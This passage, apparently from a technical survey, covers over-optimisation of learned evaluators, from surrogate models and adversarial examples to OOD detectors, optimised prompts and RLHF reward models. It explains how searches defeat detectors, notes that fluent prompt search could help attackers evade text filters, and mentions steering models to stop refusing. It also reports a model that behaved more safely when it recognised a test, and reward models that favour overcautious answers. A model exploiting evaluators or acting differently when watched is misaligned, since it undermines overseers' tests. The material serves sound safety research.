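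*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that penalises high predictions at unfamiliar inputs. To find these inputs, the method runs the first few steps of gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate and collects the inputs that the search reaches. It then retrains the surrogate with an extra loss term that penalises high predictions at those inputs. The usual squared error opposes this downward pressure only at the training examples.

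The extra term targets the inputs that the search favours and needs no distance measure or threshold, but the user still has to choose its strength. The term can't distinguish false improvements from real ones, because the true output is unknown for both, so a strong setting hides genuine extremes just as a tight distance limit does.

Dao and colleagues object that a few steps of gradient ascent explore only a small part of the unfamiliar region. A longer search, or an evolutionary algorithm that jumps elsewhere, can reach inputs where training never lowered the predictions. They instead penalise a surrogate if small changes to its parameters would change its average prediction by a lot. They reason that if the true function is among the models reachable by such small changes, the surrogate's predictions must be close to the truth. Adding this penalty to existing methods often improved their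 results, by up to 9.6%. But the true function is not guaranteed to be among those models, and the average prediction can change little even when predictions change a lot at the inputs a search would choose.

### Why good average accuracy is not enough

These methods all try to make the model reliable on the inputs the search reaches. Accuracy on ordinary test data does not guarantee this. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. These functions are easy to minimise if they can be evaluated at any chosen input, and a moderate number of examples is enough to predict them accurately on average. But no method can reliably find, from examples alone, an input whose value is much closer than 0.5 to the minimum unless the number of examples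 grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Both facts can be true because the location of the minimum depends on details that affect very few inputs. A sample almost certainly misses these details, and a model that gets them wrong is still accurate nearly everywhere else. Ma and Zhao's earlier result that a model with a very high $R^2$ can still pick the worst candidate has a similar explanation.

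Qian and colleagues propose requiring the model to be accurate only at the inputs the search evaluates, not everywhere. They prove that this is enough for several combinations of problem and search method. One is using a greedy search, which adds the best remaining item at each step, to choose $k$ items, such as sensor sites, when each item brings less benefit the later it is added. The table shows the share of the best possible value that this search is guaranteed to achieve.

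| Items to choose | No model error | Errors of up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 59% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% |

The guarantee falls further with 100 items because each step can add a mistake. A search may do much better than its guarantee, but the table shows why an error that seems harmless in a single prediction can matter over a long search. For gradient searches on convex functions, Qian and colleagues require the model's gradients, rather than its values, to be accurate along the path.

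A distance penalty makes the model's predictions along the search path more likely to be accurate, but it does not guarantee accuracy. The path also depends on the model's errors, so an engineer can't list the inputs the search will visit before running it.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, ask instead whether the model ranks designs correctly. They consider the chance that it places a nearly optimal design below a worse one. Their upper bound on this chance includes a term proportional to

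$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{M})\big]$$

which is the average distance of the nearly optimal designs from the region $\mathcal{M}$ that the training data occupy. If the best designs are far from the data, the bound becomes useless even with unlimited data from the same region.

They conclude that in such cases no method limited to existing data can avoid overoptimistic predictions. The bound doesn't quite prove this. It shows only that the guarantee disappears, and a model that has learned the right pattern could still rank distant designs correctly. In one of their tests, they trained on the worst 60% of the designs for a standard two-variable function. A network trained to rank designs recovered all three of the function's peaks, but one trained to predict values did not. However, ranking errors increased when the test included designs further from the data.

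Their ranking method also did well on five standard design problems, with an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods published since 2024. On a task of finding superconducting materials, its best design scored 0.506, while the best design in the data scored 0.400. Qian and colleagues report that a method that learns from sequences of improving designs had an average rank of 3.1 among 25 methods. The two methods were ranked against different competitors, so these averages do not show which is better.

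In Lyu and colleagues' tests, each method proposes 128 designs, the researchers evaluate all of them on the true function, and only the best one counts. A method can score well even if 127 of its predictions are badly wrong. The scores therefore show how useful a model is for choosing which experiments to run, but give little evidence of whether it could replace them.

### Auditing the search with fresh experiments

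The most direct way to check the model's accuracy where the search goes is to run new experiments there. If the search produces a single final design, the engineer can test that design. The surrogate has still replaced the experiments on all the rejected candidates, which is usually most of the saving. In the qubit study, simulating all 50,000 random layouts would have taken more than 1,500 hours, while simulating 100 took a little over three.

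If the search will run many times, for example to produce a new design for each customer, testing every result may cost too much. An audit of a random sample can then limit the failure rate. Suppose that an engineer tests $n$ designs chosen at random from the search's results and finds that none has an unacceptable error. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

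That is about 10% after 30 tests and 1% after 300. Seidel and colleagues tested 100 layouts from their main design network, and 3 broke basic layout rules, for instance because metal parts overlapped. A standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.6% to 8.5%.

Such a result applies only to the kind of search that produced the sample. The qubit audit took its targets from held-out records, so it doesn't show how the network would perform on a request for an unusually extreme qubit. Changing the surrogate, the penalty weight or the number of search steps can also lead the search to different inputs, which calls for a new audit.

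The engineer can also use an audit to choose the distance threshold instead of guessing it. They run the search at several thresholds, test a few designs from each, and plot the gap between predicted and measured output against distance from the data. The largest threshold at which the gap stays acceptable is a reasonable choice. Unlike a test on random inputs, this measures the model's errors on the designs that the search selects. If the measurements are noisy, the engineer should repeat the experiment on the winning design, because the optimizer's curse applies here too, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true output.

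## Can an input pass the distance test and still fool the model?

When inputs have many dimensions, a search can change a model's output greatly while barely changing the input's distance from the training data. The best-known results of such searches are adversarial examples, which differ only slightly from ordinary inputs but which the model gets badly wrong. In a typical case, a classifier confidently assigns a photograph to the wrong class after a change too small for a person to see.

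### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the effect with a linear model. If the output is $w^\top x$ and each of the $n$ coordinates moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No coordinate moves by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total effect grows with the number of coordinates.

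"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, that misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When every pixel was shifted by a quarter of the range between blank and full ink, in whichever direction made an error more likely, the classifier misclassified 99% of the images, although people can still read such digits. On a large photograph classifier, shifting the pixels of one image by the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the answer.

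The direction of a change to the input matters more than its size, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network on ordinary digits, and it misclassified 89% of adversarial ones. Training with random noise left the error rate between 86% and 90%, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 18%.

### A shift that distance tests miss

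Suppose a linear model has 10,000 independent inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its weights all have size $w$ but may differ in sign. Over the training data, the output has a standard deviation of $w\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100w$. Moving every coordinate of an ordinary input by 0.1 in the harmful direction changes the output by 10,000 × 0.1$w$ = 1,000$w$, or ten standard deviations.

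If $s_i$ is the direction in which coordinate $i$ moves (1 or −1), the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean changes by

$$\sum_i \big[(x_i + 0.1 s_i)^2 - x_i^2\big] = 100 + 0.2\sum_i s_i x_i$$

The last term averages zero and has a standard deviation of 20, so the squared distance rises by about 100. The squared distance has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or about 141, over the data, so the new value is not unusual. The table compares four tests.

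| Test | Typical value before | After the shift | Natural spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 100.0 | 100.5 | 0.7 |
| Number of coordinates beyond 3 | 27 | 28 | 5 |
| Projection on a random direction | 0 | about 0.1 either way | 1 |
| Projection on the direction of the shift | 0 | 10 | 1 |

A shift of 0.1 is far too small to trigger a hinge at 3 by itself, so almost all of the few coordinates beyond 3 were already there before the shift. The shifted input also stays inside the thin shell where the data lie, so it passes even a test that rejects the empty centre, which the radius dilemma left open.

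Distance to the nearest training input also fails if the threshold has to be loose enough to accept new data. With a million training inputs, a new input is typically about 137 from its nearest neighbour. If the search starts from a training input, the shifted input is only 10 from it, so it passes. Measuring distance from the starting example works better, because a threshold of 3 then limits the change in output to three standard deviations.

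Such shifts can be longer when the number of coordinates $d$ is larger. A shift that raises the squared distance by one standard deviation typically has length $(2d)^{1/4}$, which is 2.1 for 10 coordinates, 3.8 for 100 and 11.9 for 10,000. It can move a linear model's output by that many of the output's own standard deviations.

The change shows up only in the projection onto the direction of the shift, so the tester must know that direction in advance. Trying random directions won't work, because each one picks up only about a hundredth of the shift. For a linear model, the weights give the direction, but the projection is then the prediction in different units, and limiting it would reject every extreme prediction, accurate or not. To reject only the inaccurate ones, the tester would need to know the direction in which the model's error grows, and could then use it to correct the model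 instead.

An extreme prediction can still be accurate when the input passes the distance test, however. Suppose the true function is also linear, the model accounts for 99% of its variation, and the errors in the weights are unrelated to the true weights. The standard deviation of the model's errors is then one tenth of the output's. An adversarial search that moves a distance of 10 in the direction where the error grows fastest produces an error of one output standard deviation, ten times the typical error. An extremal search that moves the same distance ends with a prediction only about 1% too high.

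Neural networks are not linear, so this arithmetic only partly explains their failures. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where a network's linear pieces begin and end. The line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause: networks store more features than they have room for, and the features interfere with each other. It also acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted.

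### Errors off the data surface

Real data rarely fill their input space. Each handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, but the outer pixels are nearly always blank and neighbouring pixels tend to change together. The images therefore lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimate that the MNIST manifold has between 13 and 38 dimensions, depending on the method. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, their estimates range from 9 to 32.

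A model can give a false output for an input off this surface, such as a digit with faint patterns in its background, or for an input on it, such as an ordinary-looking digit. These errors have different causes and need different remedies.

The training data barely constrain the model off the surface. If a background pixel has the same value in every image of a group, its weight adds only a constant to the output for that group, so nothing in training makes that weight small. A search can then change the output by changing that pixel. Haldar and colleagues prove that for certain two-layer ReLU networks, the change needed for a misclassification shrinks as the gap between the number of input dimensions and the number of surface dimensions grows. When the change is measured by the largest change to any one pixel, it shrinks towards zero. Their proof assumes well-separated clusters and training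 that has fully converged. It implies that needlessly high image resolution makes a classifier easier to attack.

A Mahalanobis distance penalty can help here because it is most sensitive in directions where the data hardly vary. If a direction has a standard deviation of 0.001, a change of 0.01 counts as ten standard deviations. But regularising the covariance can hide the change. Adding 0.01 to every variance raises that standard deviation to 0.1, so the same change counts as only a tenth of a standard deviation.

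*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) measured how far adversarial examples leave the surface. The researchers generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and distortions, so they knew exactly which images were on the surface. They then attacked a classifier by changing pixels and found the closest image on the surface to each adversarial example. This was nearly always the original image, which means that the attacks had left the surface almost at right angles. They found the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the surface around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

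### Errors on the surface

Stutz and colleagues also searched along the surface. They changed the settings that generated each letter, such as its rotation, rather than its pixels. For real images, they trained a generative model for each class and changed the short code from which it produces an image. These searches also found misclassified images, though with much more difficulty.

They repeated both kinds of attack on classifiers trained with between 250 and 40,000 images. More training images lowered test error and the success rate of attacks along the surface, but barely changed the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks, which move inputs off the surface.

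A distance penalty can discourage a search from leaving the surface the data lie on, but it can't remove the model's errors on that surface, because the inputs that cause them are as close to the data as any real example. The evidence is clearest for the generated letters. For real images, the generative models only approximated the surface, and some of the faces they produced were unrealistic.

Errors on the surface can exist even when ordinary testing finds none. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues then ran an adversarial search that could move only along the sphere it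 started on, so every point it reached was a valid input with a known correct answer.

The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. All points on the inner sphere are the same distance from the mean, so a penalty on that distance can't separate the errors from the points the model gets right.

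They also prove that any model that misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere must have errors close to most points, at an average distance of at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $n$ is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance. Measured in standard deviations of a coordinate, the two distances are 2.3 and 5.2 in any number of dimensions, the same as the reliability index for failures of equal probability.

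A simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes a weighted sum of a point's squared coordinates and classifies the point as inner if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the weights were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. An ordinary point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so the errors in the weights average out. But the network misclassifies an inner point whose length is concentrated on a coordinate with a weight above 1.

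### Are such errors unavoidable?

The theorem applies only to models that make some errors, and a model of the spheres can avoid making any. The same simple network became perfect when it trained on 50 million points instead of a million. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect classifier that needs only a modest amount of data. It works because two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always about 1.41 radii apart, so the distances from a new point to the training points show which sphere it is on. Gilmer and colleagues' search found no errors below 100 dimensions, although it may have missed some.

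Real images also differ from spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST digits and lay an average of 6.59 from the digits. But a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so geometry allows classifiers far more robust than the usual ones. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to images with a fixed pixel range, but its result requires each class to take up enough of the input space, and real images occupy very little of it.

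The region of inputs that a network assigns to a class can have far more dimensions than the real images of that class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and changed it until a classifier gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. For CIFAR-10, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real images of one class varied in about 10 to 20. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". If the region for "cat" extends through nearly the whole input space, every photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network would classify as a cat.

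Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions resisted attacks better. This is a correlation, and the dimension count partly reflects the method, because images that start as noise and change only slightly keep most of the noise's variation. A distance test would easily reject those noisy images, but would have much more difficulty rejecting an image of a dog that has been moved slightly into the "cat" region.

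### Why a learned density is not a safe replacement

Since simple distances miss so much, an engineer might train a generative model to estimate the probability density of the training data and penalise inputs with low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether such models give unfamiliar images a low density. They trained one model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

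They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The house numbers averaged 2.389, compared with 3.386 for the model's own training images and 3.464 for held-out images of the same kind. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap from the held-out images adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density around $2^{3300}$ times higher. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, and two other types of generative model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers gave the CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers.

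Much of this is the empty-centre problem again. Suppose the training data follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and a second data set has the same mean but half the standard deviation. The second set lies much closer to the mean, so its typical density under the first distribution is $e^{1152}$ times that of the training data, although the first distribution would practically never produce such inputs. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) confirms that even a fitted normal distribution can reproduce the failures of deep generative models. A search that penalises low density may therefore drift towards bland inputs. The model trained on clothing gave a completely black image the highest density of any image tested.

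Other papers attribute the effect to the models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that the models don't fit the data well enough, and points out that nobody can fully check this because the true density is unknown. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes the effect to high-density regions so thin that they contain almost no probability. Its detector therefore also requires the region around an input to have enough dimensions, which improved detection.

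### Typicality tests

A typicality test accepts an input only if its density is close to the average for the training data, so it rejects densities that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply it to a batch of $M$ inputs, which passes if

$$\left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log p(x_j) - H\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

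where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. For a standard normal distribution and a single input, this accepts a shell around radius $\sqrt{d}$.

With the model trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, compared with about 1% of batches of familiar images. Much of the test's power comes from averaging over a batch, but a search usually returns one input. The test also failed outright on some pairs of data sets. One model trained on images of clothing assigned images of letters almost the same range of densities as its training data, and the test rejected only 1% of batches of letters, even with 25 images per batch.

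The 10,000-coordinate shift passes this test too, because it lowers the log density by about 50, which is less than the natural spread of 71. A typicality test reduces each input to one number, and a search can keep that number within its usual range while changing thousands of coordinates.

Better density models would not solve this problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that even with an exact density, whether an input counts as unusual can depend on the coordinates used to describe it. For example, take a standard normal variable and replace each value with the share of the distribution below it. The new variable is uniform between 0 and 1, so the values that were 0 and 5 now have equal density, and every input passes the typicality test. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that such tests need explicit assumptions about what counts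 as unusual. Mahalanobis distance stays the same under rotations and changes of unit, but it changes if an engineer replaces a variable with its logarithm.

### Do detectors answer the right question?

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and flags it if the score looks unfamiliar. Many detectors compute this score from a classifier's internal features or its uncertainty about the class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes, and an unfamiliar input can share those features.

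For example, a network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance between the network's features for the dogs and those for its training images scored 0.537 at detecting the dogs as unfamiliar, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. With detectors based on uncertainty, tested across 14 models trained on a large photograph collection, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones.

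In another test, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's score by more than 0.1 on average. But choosing the directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others. As in the 10,000-coordinate case, the useful projection depends on how the inputs will differ from the data. They also found that degrading a density model by replacing its fitted covariance with a cruder one steadily improved detection.

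These tests use new kinds of photograph, not inputs that a search has chosen. They matter most for design methods that measure distance in a network's internal representation, such as the shape-optimisation method that uses this distance to decide when to run a simulation. If the network has discarded the property that makes a shape unusual, the distance won't show that the shape is unusual.

A good average score doesn't prove that a detector is reliable either. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 15 detectors in six environments. The best scored 0.958 on the same scale, but the paper warns that alarms can't guarantee safety, and that publishing the test cases lets later detectors overfit them. Detectors can still help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*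 (2026) reports that the share of failures caught rose by 4 to 7 percentage points when detectors were added to safety classifiers for language models.

Searches that take a detector into account have often defeated it.

### Does a strong search always defeat a fixed evaluator?

Suppose an engineer combines a surrogate, a distance penalty and a detector into one fixed score. The argument against relying on this score builds on the optimizer's curse, which makes the search favour inputs that the score overrates. If the largest overestimates exceed the largest real improvements, a strong enough search will end at an overestimate. Adding another detector changes which inputs the score overrates, but the new score is still fixed and has its own errors.

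The effect of searching longer depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors have half the standard deviation of the true values. Then, on average, 80% of the winning score's lead over the average score reflects a higher true value, however many candidates the search considers. The winner's score is too high, but searching longer still finds better inputs.

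Rare, large errors are much more harmful. Suppose the evaluator is exact except that it gives one input in 10,000 a score of 20, regardless of its true value. The true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the search picks the highest score among random candidates.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has a false score | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
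| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0 |

Searching more candidates improves the result up to about 1,000, then makes it worse. With a million candidates, the chosen input is no better than a random one, even though the evaluator is right 99.99% of the time.

This supports the reply that a limited search can be safe enough. A search of 100 candidates gets most of the benefit here with little risk. But in practice nobody knows in advance how rare the errors are, and the number of evaluations is a poor measure of a search's strength. In the 10,000-coordinate model, random sampling would need about $10^{23}$ candidates to find an output ten standard deviations above average, while a gradient search can find one in a single step.

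*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) covers the same problem in AI systems that learn from or are overseen by a second, "helper" model. It considers exploitation more likely when the helper's output directly trains the main system and when that system has more computing power to find a weakness, and less likely when the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output. The same reasoning supports keeping a detector out of the search objective, as the gas turbine and refinery study did with its error-predicting network.

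The argument also fails if the evaluator has no large errors that the search can reach. This is plausible for a surrogate with few inputs and dense data. Gilmer and colleagues' simple network learned a perfect solution because its form matched the true function and it had enough examples. It is hard to show that an ordinary surrogate has no such errors, since their other network passed 20 million random tests and still had errors nearby.

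Fresh checks, such as the experiments and added simulations described earlier, avoid the argument in another way, because the evaluator's result is no longer final. They work only if they do not share the model's errors. A second surrogate trained on the same data may repeat those errors, and if the search continues until an input also passes that surrogate, the surrogate has become part of the evaluator.

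## Do distance penalties work for language models and reward models?

A search over text can't use the distances described so far, because text consists of separate symbols that can't move by a fraction of a standard deviation. Such searches penalise improbable wording instead. Training a language model to score well on a learned reward model is also a search, but it changes the probabilities of all the model's possible outputs at once, so the penalty has to compare two distributions. Both penalties have helped in tests, but the usual penalty on distributions can fail to stop a rare output that the reward model greatly overrates.

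### Why standard deviations say little about text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a fixed vector, its embedding. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens therefore has only 50,000 possible embeddings. A gradient search that adjusts the embeddings directly will almost always end at vectors that match no token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that replacing each vector with the nearest token can then lose the effect the search was meant to produce.

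Limiting the distance from the mean doesn't prevent this, because a vector midway between two token embeddings is never further from the mean than the more distant of the two. A meaningless sequence of 12 common words can also stay within the limit, since every embedding matches the training data exactly. Whether text is natural depends on how likely each token is after the ones before it, which a language model can estimate.

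### Fluent dreaming

Thompson and colleagues use these estimates to search for a prompt that strongly activates a chosen part of a language model, such as one neuron, while remaining plausible text. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, their method maximises

$$f(t) - \lambda H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation and $p$ is the probability a language model gives each token. The cross-entropy $H$ is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. The researchers want to understand the neuron itself, so its activation can't be a false output in the earlier sense. The only risk is that the search returns a prompt nobody would write.

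Tokens are discrete, so the method uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. It keeps eight prompts. In each of 300 rounds, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with one of the 512 most promising candidates for that position. It then picks the best prompt for each of eight values of the weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, so the user can choose how to trade activation against fluency after seeing the results.

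The experiments used Pythia-12B, an open language model. Twelve-token passages from its training text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues count a prompt as within the training distribution if its cross-entropy is below about 6, two standard deviations above the average.

In one test, the search looked for prompts that made "dog" the most likely next token without containing the word. The table shows five of the prompts it found, with cross-entropy given in standard deviations above the average.

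| Cross-entropy | Standard deviations above average | Probability of "dog" relative to the likeliest other token |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4.5 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 5.3 | 1.5 | 26 |
| 8.8 | 4.7 | 97 |
| 9.8 | 5.6 | 101 |

Most of the improvement came from prompts still within the limit. The relative probability of "dog" rose more than a hundredfold between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations, then only quadrupled over the next four standard deviations. But a prompt within the limit can still look strange. The one at 1.5 standard deviations was "canine not running is shown by 1. >The".

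The fluency penalty also has no threshold, so it always favours more predictable text, even when it is already more predictable than ordinary writing. With a large $\lambda$, this could push the search towards stock phrases and repetition, much as a low-density penalty on images can favour bland ones. A hinge that penalises only cross-entropy above 6 would avoid this.

Thompson and colleagues also studied a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". At a cross-entropy of about 4, the search found activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than any in 500 million tokens of real text. Some of the prompts combined several such phrases or misspelled them, and these prompts would be hard to find by reading the training data. But the results depended heavily on the random start. Across 60 runs, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so one failed run is weak evidence that no strong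 prompt exists.

The advantage over real text was also smaller in a broader test, in which Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that pushed the model's hidden activations in 50 random directions at each of seven layers. Without a fluency limit, the search beat the best prompts from 100 million tokens of real text. When they kept only results with a cross-entropy below 6, the real text did slightly better.

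### How optimised prompts differ from natural ones

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied what a search produces without a fluency penalty. They took natural prompts and searched for different prompts that made a model continue in almost the same way. In one example, for a small model trained on children's stories, the natural prompt was "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." and the optimised prompt began "Timothy telling None display colours page wipes Pete".

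They compared such pairs on this model and 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Optimised prompts used tokens that were rarer in the training data, at least for the two models whose training data the researchers could check. Optimised prompts also used the vocabulary more evenly. On a scale where 1 means every token is equally common, they scored 0.90 for the story model and 0.93 for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for natural prompts. The most influential token was often a punctuation mark in both kinds of prompt, so this doesn't help to tell them apart.

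A simple classifier that used only a few of the models' hidden activations could separate optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. Melamed and colleagues suggest using such a classifier to flag attacks on chatbots. They also switched off the activations that best separated the two groups. In most layers, this disrupted natural prompts about as much as optimised ones, so the activations that distinguish optimised prompts are probably not what makes them work.

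These results may not hold for fluent prompts. Thompson and colleagues expect their method could help attackers get past filters that detect improbable text. An attacker who knows the classifier could also add the classifier's score to the search.

### Searching hidden activations

Another approach is to skip the text and search over the model's hidden activations, the vectors that it computes partway through processing a prompt. These can change gradually, so gradient steps and distance limits work again. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use such a search to make models more robust. Their training method solves

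$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(h_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden activation for training example $i$, $g_\theta$ is the rest of the network, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. The inner search finds the change $\delta_i$ that causes the largest error, and training then adjusts the network to withstand it.

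The limit $\epsilon$ is essential because a large enough change could turn the activations for one sentence into those for another, and the model would then be right to change its answer. Casper and colleagues also clip the altered activations to the range found in the current batch of examples, to keep the search out of irrelevant regions. This is a box-shaped trust region, so it doesn't rule out unusual combinations of activations. They thought scaling the distance by each neuron's spread might matter, because some neurons vary much more than others, but they found no clear difference.

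The method belongs to a family called relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary can choose from a larger set than the real inputs. This can reveal a weakness even if nobody knows which input would trigger it, but some of the failures it finds could never happen with real inputs.

Casper and colleagues compared the method, which searches hidden activations, with standard adversarial training, which changes the inputs. They measured how well each combined ordinary accuracy with resistance to new kinds of attack. The improvement from searching hidden activations was 68% greater on photographs but only 1.1% greater on a text classification task, so the evidence is much weaker for language. In some settings, both kinds of training also made a language model more responsive to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted.

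### Does any text produce the altered activations?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering a model almost never produces activations that match those of a real prompt. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden activations to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing requests. A model with a limited prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts, so real prompts produce only finitely many activation vectors. These vectors are isolated points in a continuous space, and a typical steering vector has zero probability of moving one exactly onto another. Even if a researcher chooses the steering vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

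The theorem covers only exact matches. Even if the activations were changed by only one part in a billion, no real prompt would produce them exactly, although the change would hardly affect the model's behaviour. For a distance limit, it matters whether some prompt produces activations close enough to have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues looked for such prompts in three models by working backwards from the altered activations and by trying prompts that contained many examples of the desired behaviour. They found no close match, but such a search can't rule one out.

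*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) gives another reason to expect a gap. It found that popular steering methods don't change activations the way prompts do. A prompt's effect varies in size from token to token, while ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. Learning a separate strength for each token made steering more effective.

A failure under altered activations doesn't show that a user could cause the same failure with a prompt, but it can still be informative. Mishra and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses until researchers suppressed the activations associated with recognising a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour then reached 8% in one trial. There may be no prompt that produces exactly that internal state, but the result suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look safer than it was.

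### Training against a reward model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This last stage is an extremal search on the reward model. Like other such searches, it can find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong, such as repetitive or overcautious answers.

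The usual guard penalises the difference between the distribution of responses after training, $\pi$, and the original distribution, $\pi_0$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which for a single prompt is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

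Here $\hat r(y)$ is the predicted reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the distributions are identical. Developers estimate it by summing the changes in log probability over the tokens of sampled responses.

An alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which isn't the same thing as the chi-squared distribution used earlier to set thresholds:

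$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

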